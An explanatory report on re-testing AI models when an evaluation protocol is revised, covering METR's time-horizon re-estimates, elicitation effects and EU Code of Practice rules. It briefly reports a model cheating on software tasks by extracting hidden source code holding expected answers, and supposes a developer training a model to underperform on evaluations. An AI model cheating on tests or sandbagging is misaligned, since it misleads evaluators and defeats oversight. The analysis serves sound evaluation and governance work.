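# Re-testing already assessed AI models after a test protocol is revised

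## What a revised test does to an earlier finding

A test protocol is the written method by which evaluators test an AI model. It sets the tasks, the tools the model may use, the effort evaluators put in, the scoring, and the limit, which is the score or capability level above which the model counts as non-compliant. A law or treaty that restricts what AI models can do needs such a protocol. AI testing is a young field, so whoever maintains the protocol will have to revise it often. After each revision, someone must decide whether to retest the models assessed under the old version, how long to give their developers, and how far to rely on the earlier results in the meantime. Regulators of computer chips, cars and medical devices face the same decision when a test changes but the product does not.

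### Why a capability limit needs a protocol

Nobody can tell what a large AI model can do from its design, because developers produce it by training, which means adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) until it performs well. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then".

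A rule-maker can partly avoid the problem by regulating something easier to measure. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). But training computation is only a proxy for ability, so the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* also covers capabilities evaluated directly, with tools that include "indicators and benchmarks" (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). One proposal in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* is to run the model on several benchmarks, combine the scores into one weighted number, and compare it with a threshold that the enforcement authority sets.

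Limits written in words need a test protocol even more. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in the US Congress by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". An inspector cannot apply that phrase to a particular model without first deciding which tasks count and how skilled the humans used for comparison should be.

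Suppose a treaty sets the limit at 40 on a 100-point scale. Evaluators test a model under version 1 of the protocol, and it scores 31. Its margin, the distance between the score and the limit, is 9 points. They record the finding as "below the limit, version 1".

### How the same weights come to score higher

The score of 31 depends on both the model and how the evaluators ran it. Evaluators use prompting, tools, computing time or fine-tuning (a little extra training) to bring out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. They get better at it, so the same weights can score higher a year later.

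The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect in 2026 by changing only the token budget, which caps how many tokens, or word fragments, a model may read and write on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks each model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the longest ones first, and a recorded failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

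Almost anyone intent on misuse could afford the larger budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, the average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10. AISI illustrates the effect of a larger budget with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

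How much a larger budget raises a score depends heavily on the subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than evaluators typically allow. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains expert mathematics problems, and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields. They rose by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, although the budget grew about 600-fold. Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from software that showed the model whether each answer was right, which a real user might not have. The gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is more realistic in hacking, since an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

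A model's score depends on its scaffold as well as on computing time. A scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent, including its instructions, tools and rules for planning and retrying. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks, and the choice of scaffold changed the score of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by as much as 28 points. However, that figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault (the gap is 14 points if they count as failures), and the weakest scaffold also had a different set of tools. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, with a simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public one.

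According to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for this coding benchmark on 12 February 2026 and ran key models again. Their performance improved "significantly", and Epoch's default graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade.

Small shifts in score need no such explanation. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model on a 198-question science test, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A margin of two or three points on a test of that size means very little.

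There is no reason to expect improvements in elicitation methods to run out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there will always be some further way to raise a model's performance, and so no clear point at which evaluators have done enough. It adds that a technique found later may reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. Some rules set a standard that rises as methods improve. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in a passage that the Future of Life Institute compares with eight developers' practices, requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods".

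### Changes to the model, the limit and the method

Now suppose evaluators adopt version 2 of the treaty's protocol, which has a bigger token budget and a better scaffold, and the same model scores 46. It has gone from 9 points under the limit to 6 points over. Two other events could have made it non-compliant, and they call for different responses.

The developer might have changed the model, by training it further and shipping the result. The old finding never described that new model, so it needs a test of its own. (An evaluator who fine-tunes a copy in the laboratory, to see what it can do, has not changed the model in this sense. That is elicitation, and the product on the market stays as it was.)

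Or the treaty's members might have lowered the limit, say from 40 to 30. The measurement of 31 would still be sound, so nobody would need to run the test again, only compare 31 with the new limit.

In this case, the weights and the limit of 40 are unchanged, and only the method is new. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act treats changes to the limit and the method as separate powers. In a single sentence, it lets the Commission amend the thresholds and also supplement the benchmarks and indicators. The separation is harder to keep under the Sanders and Casar proposal, which covers a system that exhibits the forbidden capabilities "or can easily be modified to exhibit" them. If a researcher discovers an easy modification, a model that was outside the ban may fall inside it with no change to its weights or to the law.

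A new method can also tighten the limit without a vote. Suppose the treaty's drafters chose 40 because models that scored 40 under version 1 had given hackers real help. If version 2 lifts every score by 15 points, those models now score 55, and a limit still set at 40 applies to much weaker ones. The drafters would then have to raise the limit to keep its meaning. If they instead chose 40 for what it directly measures, such as completing 40% of a set of realistic attacks, the limit should stay at 40, because version 2 measures the same thing better. Whoever revises a protocol has to say which of these applies. Otherwise, the developer of the model that scored 46 can fairly reply that its score and the limit are on different scales.

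### Errors in both directions

So far, the revision has shown that a finding of "below the limit" was wrong. Barnett and Thiergart call this a false negative, in which evaluators fail to bring out an ability and conclude that the model lacks it. Faulty tasks can also produce false negatives. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved. They found that 59.4% had flaws in the tests or the problem description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Many of the tests rejected working solutions.

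The same audit also found a cause of the opposite error, a wrong "above the limit". Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some of the tasks, so those tasks must have been in its training data. Such a model scores higher than its skill warrants. OpenAI then recommended a replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The faults again cause errors in both directions, because some tests fail correct work and others are too limited to catch incomplete work. Human reviewers picked overly limited tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

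Revising the scoring rules alone can change whether a model is found to exceed a limit. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Under a treaty limit of 100 hours, the finding would therefore depend on how the protocol scored cheating. METR regards neither number as a robust measurement, which is a reason to be wary of treating either finding as settled.

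A revision can lower scores as well as raise them, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of METR's own test, did both. A developer has good reason to request a re-test if a test wrongly puts its model above the limit, but no reason to if the test wrongly puts it below. A system that re-tests only on request will therefore mostly find models that were wrongly put above the limit.

### What should follow from the 46

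On the facts given, the developer of the model that scored 31 and then 46 did nothing wrong. It submitted the model to the test that the treaty prescribed, and 31 was the correct result of that test. The developer would have been at fault if it had known of the better scaffold and hidden it, or had trained the model to do badly on the evaluators' tasks. Otherwise, punishing it for the months before the revision would mean punishing it for not using a method that the protocol did not contain.

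Yet the treaty's members set the limit because of what someone could do with a model above it, and that does not depend on whether the developer was at fault. If the result of 46 is sound and the limit still means what it did before, the model was over the limit all along. The developer can therefore be blameless for the past and still need to act now, by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

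The example is also tidier than a regulator's actual position, because the 46 exists only once somebody has run the new test. On the day version 2 takes effect, the regulator holds a list of old scores and three decisions to make:

- Who is re-tested? It could be every model, only those still in use, or only those whose margin the new method might plausibly wipe out. A model that scored 12 is a less urgent case than one that scored 31.
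- How long does the grace period run? Evaluators need time to do the work, and a dangerous model stays available while they do it.
- What is the old finding worth in the meantime? It might keep its full force, count only as provisional evidence, or count for nothing.

Regulators have a small set of instruments for answering these questions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-test | Testing a model or product again under the revised protocol when it has not itself changed | Evaluators run the same weights under version 2 and record 46. |
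| Reassessment | A fresh judgement on whether the earlier conclusion still holds, with or without a re-test | Experts read the logs behind the 31, see that most failures came from exhausted budgets, and withdraw the finding. |
| Grace period | The time during which an old finding still counts although the new protocol is in force | Version 2 takes effect on 1 January, and the 31 remains valid until 30 June. |
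| Grandfathering | Letting an old finding stand, with or without an end date, for what evaluators assessed before the revision | The model stays in use on the strength of its 31, while a rival's new model must pass version 2. |
| Sunset date | The date on which findings under the old protocol stop counting | On 1 July every version 1 finding lapses. |
| Conversion | Estimating the new result from the old one, by a formula or a model, in place of a re-test | The regulator adds 12 points, the average gain among models already re-tested, and records an estimated 43. |

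Converting the old score takes the least work of these options and is the easiest to get wrong. In the measurements by McFadyen and colleagues, the average gain on FrontierMath was 11.7 points plus or minus 11.0, so adding a flat 12 points to every old score would overstate the result for some models and understate it for others. On HealthBench, the same addition would be wrong for practically all of them. AISI is working on ways to forecast a model's high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, which would need some new testing but much less than a full re-test. It still lists whether such forecasts are possible as an open question.

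## METR's re-estimate of older models in 2026

In January 2026 METR revised its test and retested a number of older models. The results had no legal effect, since METR publishes research estimates and nobody needs its approval to release a model. METR reported the old and new scores side by side, so readers can see how much the revision changed the scores of models that had not changed.

The score is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at it. Each task has a length, which is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR usually gets this by timing contractors and averaging their successful attempts, and otherwise relies mostly on an expert's estimate. The model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its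 chance of success from the length of the task. On a task of length t, that chance is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

with h and β fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the model works on them, which is usually several times less than a human would need. Nor does it mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

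### From 170 tasks to 228

METR calls the old test Time Horizon 1.0 and the new one Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST, an existing collection, and passed METR's quality checks only after Time Horizon 1.0 appeared. Of the 53 updates, 27 changed the task's definition, 13 changed the estimate of how long a human needs, and 13 changed both. METR generally changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, a model could easily cheat on it, or its scoring contained errors. Only 102 of the 228 tasks were carried over unchanged.

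The revision helped most at the difficult end, where the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Estimates for strong models also became tighter. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, so the human times for the other 26 are estimates.

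METR also replaced the software that runs the tests, moving from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

### Fourteen of 33 models

METR had 1.0 scores for 33 models and re-estimated 14 of them. It says it left out the others because some were no longer publicly available, some, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some had been so far behind the best models at release that a new score was unlikely to alter the trend METR was tracking.

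METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but it used the old software, so their new scores come from a hybrid of the two protocols.

A regulator would not have to accept all of these reasons. A developer that withdraws a model from sale usually still has the weights, and a treaty could require it to keep them and let inspectors run them. Most old models that cannot use modern tools are too weak to be near any limit worth setting. METR's third reason suits a researcher plotting progress, because only the leading models determine the trend. A regulator would instead choose which models to re-test by how close they are to the limit, and a model well behind the leaders can still be close to it.

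### Older models went down and newer ones went up

METR's table of changes gives both an old and a new score for seven models. Horizons are in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets. The two GPT-4 entries are versions from March (0314) and November (1106) 2023.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
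| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the new software. To separate these causes, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 barely changed, from 56 minutes under Vivaria to 59 under Inspect, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 and o3 from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164.

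Some of those shifts are as large in percentage terms as the ones in the table, although the tasks were identical. Sonnet 4.5, for example, gained 34%. When METR compared results task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and it concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts. Yet on the new tasks o3 scored about the same under both, with 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. This fits METR's view that the software had little consistent effect. The shifts could still matter to a developer whose model is near a limit. If the limit had been 150 minutes, Sonnet 4.5 would have crossed it with the same weights on the same tasks. GPT-5, which moved most among the newer models, was not part of this comparison, so no one can tell how much of its 55% rise came from the tasks, the software or chance.

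The new tasks also changed what the test measures. METR thinks they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" because it considers the new suite better overall. This makes the rise in GPT-5's score hard to interpret legally. A regulator could say that the old test underestimated the model. GPT-5's developer could answer that a three-hour horizon on the new tasks is different from a three-hour horizon on the old ones, and METR's account would partly support that argument.

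METR had no version 1.1 scores for models from before 2023, so for its long-run trend it "stitched" the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new scores for later models. The doubling time for horizons on this trend stayed at 196 days, but among models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131.

Any regulator that re-tests only some of its models will also end up with a list that mixes scores from the old and new protocols. This has little effect on a long trend. Horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, growing more than a thousandfold, so a 50% error in one model's score is small by comparison. But the same error can put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

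### A limit of 180 minutes

If a treaty had banned models with a horizon above 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have passed by 42 minutes under version 1.0 and failed by 34 minutes under version 1.1.

The intervals do not support either verdict. GPT-5's old interval runs from 68 to 281 minutes and its new one from 117 to 480, and the 180-minute limit lies well inside both. If these are 95% intervals and the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-5 was over the limit is about one in four under the old result and about two in three under the new one. The revision should have changed the regulator's opinion, but the regulator could not have been confident on either date.

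The intervals mainly describe how much the score might change if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks. This source of error matters because the treaty's members presumably care whether a model can do three-hour tasks in general. One could object that a treaty that annexes a particular set of tasks makes those tasks the standard, so it should ignore the intervals and consider only the variation between runs. That variation is smaller, so using it alone would make findings firmer on paper.

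The result therefore depends on how the protocol turns an interval into a finding. If a model passes only when its whole interval is below 180 minutes, GPT-5 fails under both versions, but o3 passes under 1.0, where its interval ends at 165, and fails under 1.1, where it ends at 201. If a model fails only when its whole interval is above 180, GPT-5 passes under both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 also passes, even though its new estimate is 320 minutes, because its interval starts at 170. The choice of rule determines whether the test's imprecision counts for or against a model, and the test is imprecise enough for this to have a large effect.

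Even these intervals omit the uncertainty in each task's human time, which METR treats as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for the humans who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more robust than any single model's score.

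Under the invented limit of 180 minutes, a regulator would have wanted to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max first, because its old score was 173 minutes. METR had not re-estimated the model when it announced version 1.1 in January, but added it to the current results a few days later, on 3 February, according to its update log. By late March, METR had also fitted a 1.1 curve for Claude Opus 4.1, which brought the number of re-estimated models to 16 of the original 33.

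### A correction that needed no new runs

On 3 March 2026 METR changed the scores again, this time without running new tests, to correct a statistical mistake. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves (regularization), which made every curve slightly shallower than the data justified. METR reports that removing the penalty's effect lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The January scores in the table predate this correction.

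A 16% reduction would be enough to bring GPT-5's estimate from 214 minutes back to 180. The same weights could then have passed in December, failed in January and passed again in March, with the last change caused by a line of code. An evaluator that has kept the results of every run can make this kind of correction with little work, because it can recompute all the scores at once. It can also correct the scores of models that no one can run any more. A re-test has neither advantage, so a protocol has good reason to require evaluators to store the results of individual runs along with the final score.

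METR also tried other reasonable ways to fit the curve, where it is less clear than with a corrected mistake which number is better. These lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in that analysis, was especially sensitive. The standard method gave about 12 hours, but the estimate fell to 9 hours when METR altered the data so that the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. It fell because a few surprising failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Under a capability limit, this would give a developer a perverse incentive to improve its model's results on trivial tasks, since doing so could lower the model's estimated horizon.

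A few tasks can affect a model's estimate as much as the formula does. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. But Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few of the public machine-learning research tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them and suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

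### Why one conversion factor fails

Re-testing 14 models is a lot of work, so a regulator might prefer to re-test a few and multiply the other models' old scores by the average change. METR's figures can be used to check how accurate those estimates would have been.

The average factor (the geometric mean) across the seven models in the table is 0.96, which is close to one only because large falls among the older models cancel out the rises among the newer ones. Applying it to every model would have lowered each score by just 4%. GPT-4 1106 would have received 8.2 minutes, but the re-test gave 3.6, and GPT-5 would have received 133 minutes, but the re-test gave 214.

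Restricting the sample to newer models still leaves large errors. Without GPT-5, whose score is the one to be predicted, the newer models are Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their average factor is 1.16, which puts GPT-5 at 160 minutes. A regulator relying on the conversion would have recorded a pass under the new protocol and seen no reason to re-test the model, although a re-test would have put it over the limit. Applied to GPT-4 1106, the same factor gives 9.8 minutes, almost three times the measured score. GPT-5's own factor of 1.55 would put Claude Opus 4.5 at 448 minutes, against a measured 320.

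One difficulty in interpreting the re-estimates is that equal percentage changes in time horizon can reflect different changes in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises close to linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in this 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight change in the tasks can move the horizon by a large percentage. The 57% fall may therefore reflect quite a small difference in measured ability.

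This suggests converting scores on a scale of difficulty instead of in minutes, with a curve in place of a single factor. The European Union did something similar for cars, using a simulation of each vehicle to translate between its old and new emissions tests. But a better curve would not have predicted GPT-5's score from the models around it. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4 are all well outside the flat stretch, yet their scores rose by 55%, 29% and 18%. Some of that spread is noise, and some depends on which of the new tasks each model happened to be good at, which a regulator can learn only by running the tasks. A conversion could still help to decide which models to re-test first, but it is too crude to replace the re-test for a model anywhere near the limit.

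### One to two weeks per model

METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, though the test runs themselves should in theory finish in about a day. METR launches six runs of each task, roughly a thousand in all.

Before the runs, METR gets access to the model, learns how it behaves and tries it on a small separate set of tasks. Evaluators use these trials to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Open-weight models are harder to evaluate because METR keeps most of its tasks private and needs a hosting company that will run the model correctly without retaining any data. During the runs, infrastructure breaks or tasks turn out to need repair, so some runs have to start again. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget and searches for cheating, first with software and then by hand, with several people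 reviewing the suspicious runs.

Some of this should go faster the second time, since the evaluators already know the model. But they must repeat the checks for cheating for every new set of runs, and a scaffold that suited a model two years ago may not work with the new software. METR also has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every notable release. The same page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models still without a horizon. Re-testing old models takes time away from testing new ones, and a regulator with dozens of models to assess would face a queue.

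### The suite that followed

The best models could do most of version 1.1's expanded suite almost at once, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as "nearly saturated". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that estimate literally. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

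METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, less than ten months after version 1.1. The update adds much longer tasks and tasks with less sharply defined goals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

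Such tasks make conversion even harder. Version 1.1 consists of well-specified problems that software can mark, and a model's results on those are weak evidence of how it would do when people judge the quality of its ideas. To find out, evaluators would have to run the older models again and have people mark the work.

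## The European Union's rules for models already on the market

METR could choose which old models to re-test, and it left out about half of them. Developers that sell advanced models in the European Union have less freedom, because two EU rules cover products that were already on the market when something changed. Measure 7.6 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists an improvement in test methods among the reasons a developer must revisit its risk assessment. Article 111 of the AI Act, whose title refers to systems "already placed on the market", gives precise dates and sets out how far new legal duties apply to older products, but it does not deal with test results.

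### The justification behind a release

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, a small number by the European Commission's own account. Signatories of the Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

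In a chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, are acceptable. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability and explains how it uses them to decide what is acceptable. The Code sets no common limit like the treaty's 40 points. If the model that scored 31 were on sale in the EU, its developer would have chosen the 40-point limit itself and used the score of 31 to justify the risk as acceptable.

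The developer must also include what the Code calls a safety margin, which is an allowance for error and not simply the distance between score and limit. The margin has to cover "under-elicitation", among other errors, and take into account how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. METR's re-estimates are the kind of record a developer could use to judge that accuracy. A developer that had allowed 15 points for under-elicitation would have treated a score of 31 as a possible 46 from the start, and could not have relied on a boundary of 40.

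### When a developer must update the report

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition has come true that the developer itself named in the report as one that would defeat the justification.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and resources it has) have changed materially, for example through further training, extra tools or more computing time.
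- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Developments have undermined the external validity of the old tests (how well they predict behaviour outside the laboratory), "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods", or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

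The clause about better methods covers a revised test of an unchanged model. Computing time can make the boundary confusing, because it also appears in the example about changes to the model. A developer changes the product by giving customers a larger token budget, but evaluators change only the evidence when they discover that a budget customers already had would have produced a higher score.

It is less clear whether a better method alone requires an update. The drafters list it as an example of reasonable grounds, so on a literal reading, a material improvement in hacking tests obliges every signatory to update the report on every model it tested the old way. But the examples illustrate a general condition, which concerns the justification for a particular model. If a model scored 12 against a boundary of 40 and the better method would add 15 points, its developer could fairly say that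 the justification still holds. The best reading may lie between these two readings. The words "for other reasons" imply that the drafters already saw a better method as a reason to doubt the old assessment, so the developer should have to explain why that doubt does not apply to its model.

### A full reassessment and a partial re-test

Measure 1.2 requires the developer to carry out the full risk assessment whenever the conditions for updating its report are met. The developer must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one (which includes testing the model), and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The updated report must contain the new results and a log of what changed and why.

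However, the developer does not need to repeat parts of its earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This permission largely determines how much re-testing a change of method requires. If only the hacking tests have improved, for instance, the developer can keep its biology results.

The old hacking result is a harder case. In a full assessment, evaluators must use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, and the glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A test that was at the forefront in 2025 no longer meets that definition once someone has materially improved on it. However, the glossary's definition of "appropriate" allows methods that are only best practice, provided they suit the purpose. One of the chapter's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims) comes closest to reconciling the two definitions.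 It says that developers will often need the state of the art "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced methods.

Under this rule, the developer can keep the old result for the model that scored 12 if it can show that better elicitation would not add 28 points. Evaluators would have to re-test the model that scored 31. The developer must reassess either model once there is a ground for an update, but whether it must also re-test depends on how far the score is from the boundary. Near a boundary, a converted score would seldom meet the "conclusively" standard, given how far a conversion would have missed GPT-5's re-tested result.

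The chapter also sets a minimum for elicitation that rises without any formal revision. Evaluators must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could. So if someone publicly releases a better hacking scaffold, every later assessment of hacking risk has to take it into account.

### How long "a reasonable amount of time" is

When a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. When only the test method has improved, the developer should complete the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds. The chapter does not define "reasonable", but some of its other periods give an idea of the scale:

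| Task | Time in the Code |
|---|---|
| Design, run and analyse an evaluation | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Send the AI Office an updated report once the company has approved it | Five business days |
| Replace an assessment that relied on comparison with another model, when that model no longer counts as safe | Six months |
| Report a serious incident for the first time | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

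Twenty business days is about four weeks, somewhat longer than METR's usual minimum of one to two weeks. A developer with several models to re-test would need longer, so any period from one to six months could be defended. This range is only an inference from neighbouring rules, and Measure 7.6 does not stop a developer from arguing for a year.

Because the time runs from when the developer becomes aware, a developer could gain by not looking for better methods. The chapter limits this by requiring the developer to monitor the model for as long as it is on the market, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business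 days. Evaluators with this access can therefore try a better scaffold on an old model without waiting for the developer to decide on a re-test.

Meanwhile, the model can stay on sale. The Code does not suspend an old finding when methods improve, so the developer's earlier judgement holds until it makes a new one. However, if the developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures before going further, such as adding safeguards or, where necessary, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A preliminary run that put the model at 46 would probably trigger this duty well before the formal update was complete.

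### Why the six-month rule does not reach an unchanged model

Measure 7.6 also contains a fixed interval. If a model is among a developer's most capable on the market, the developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. This might seem to guarantee that no finding about a leading model gets old, but any one of three exemptions is enough to lift the duty:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
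- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model for every systemic risk.

The exemption for unchanged models covers cases where only the test has changed. It is difficult to argue that a model's capabilities have changed because it is found to score 46 instead of 31, since the glossary describes elicitation as work that helps to measure the capabilities a model can likely attain. On that definition, the model had the ability before anyone measured it. The six-month rule therefore does not apply to a model with the same weights and tools. It also stops applying to a model once the developer's own newer models have surpassed it.

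As a result, a flagship model that its developer keeps modifying should go through an assessment with current methods about twice a year, while an unchanged model may never go through another. This is reasonable if the concern is that models change after release, since repeating the same test on the same weights every six months would mostly reveal nothing new. But it doesn't protect against outdated tests, and unchanged models are the most likely to have outdated findings. Re-examining them when methods improve depends almost entirely on the clause about better methods, which has no fixed deadline.

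A developer could make the clause more precise by using another part of the chapter, which requires every Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Better elicitation is surely foreseeable, so a developer could write, for example, that the justification fails if a public scaffold raises the model's hacking score by more than five points. Some developers' voluntary policies already contain triggers, but under the Code each company chooses its own threshold.

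### Models excused by comparison

Under the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, developers do not have to fully test, for example, a smaller version of a model they have already assessed. The existing model serves as a "safe reference model". Its developer must have completed the full assessment and found the risks acceptable, or have put it on the market before the chapter was published. The company making the comparison also needs enough information about the reference model, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

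The second model qualifies if it raises no materially different risk scenario, has no known difference that would materially increase the risk, and scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks. The Code allows for a negligible margin of error and for minor gains in ability that do not materially affect the risk. The developer then does not need to make six-monthly updates, arrange independent external evaluations, or give outside evaluators free access to the model.

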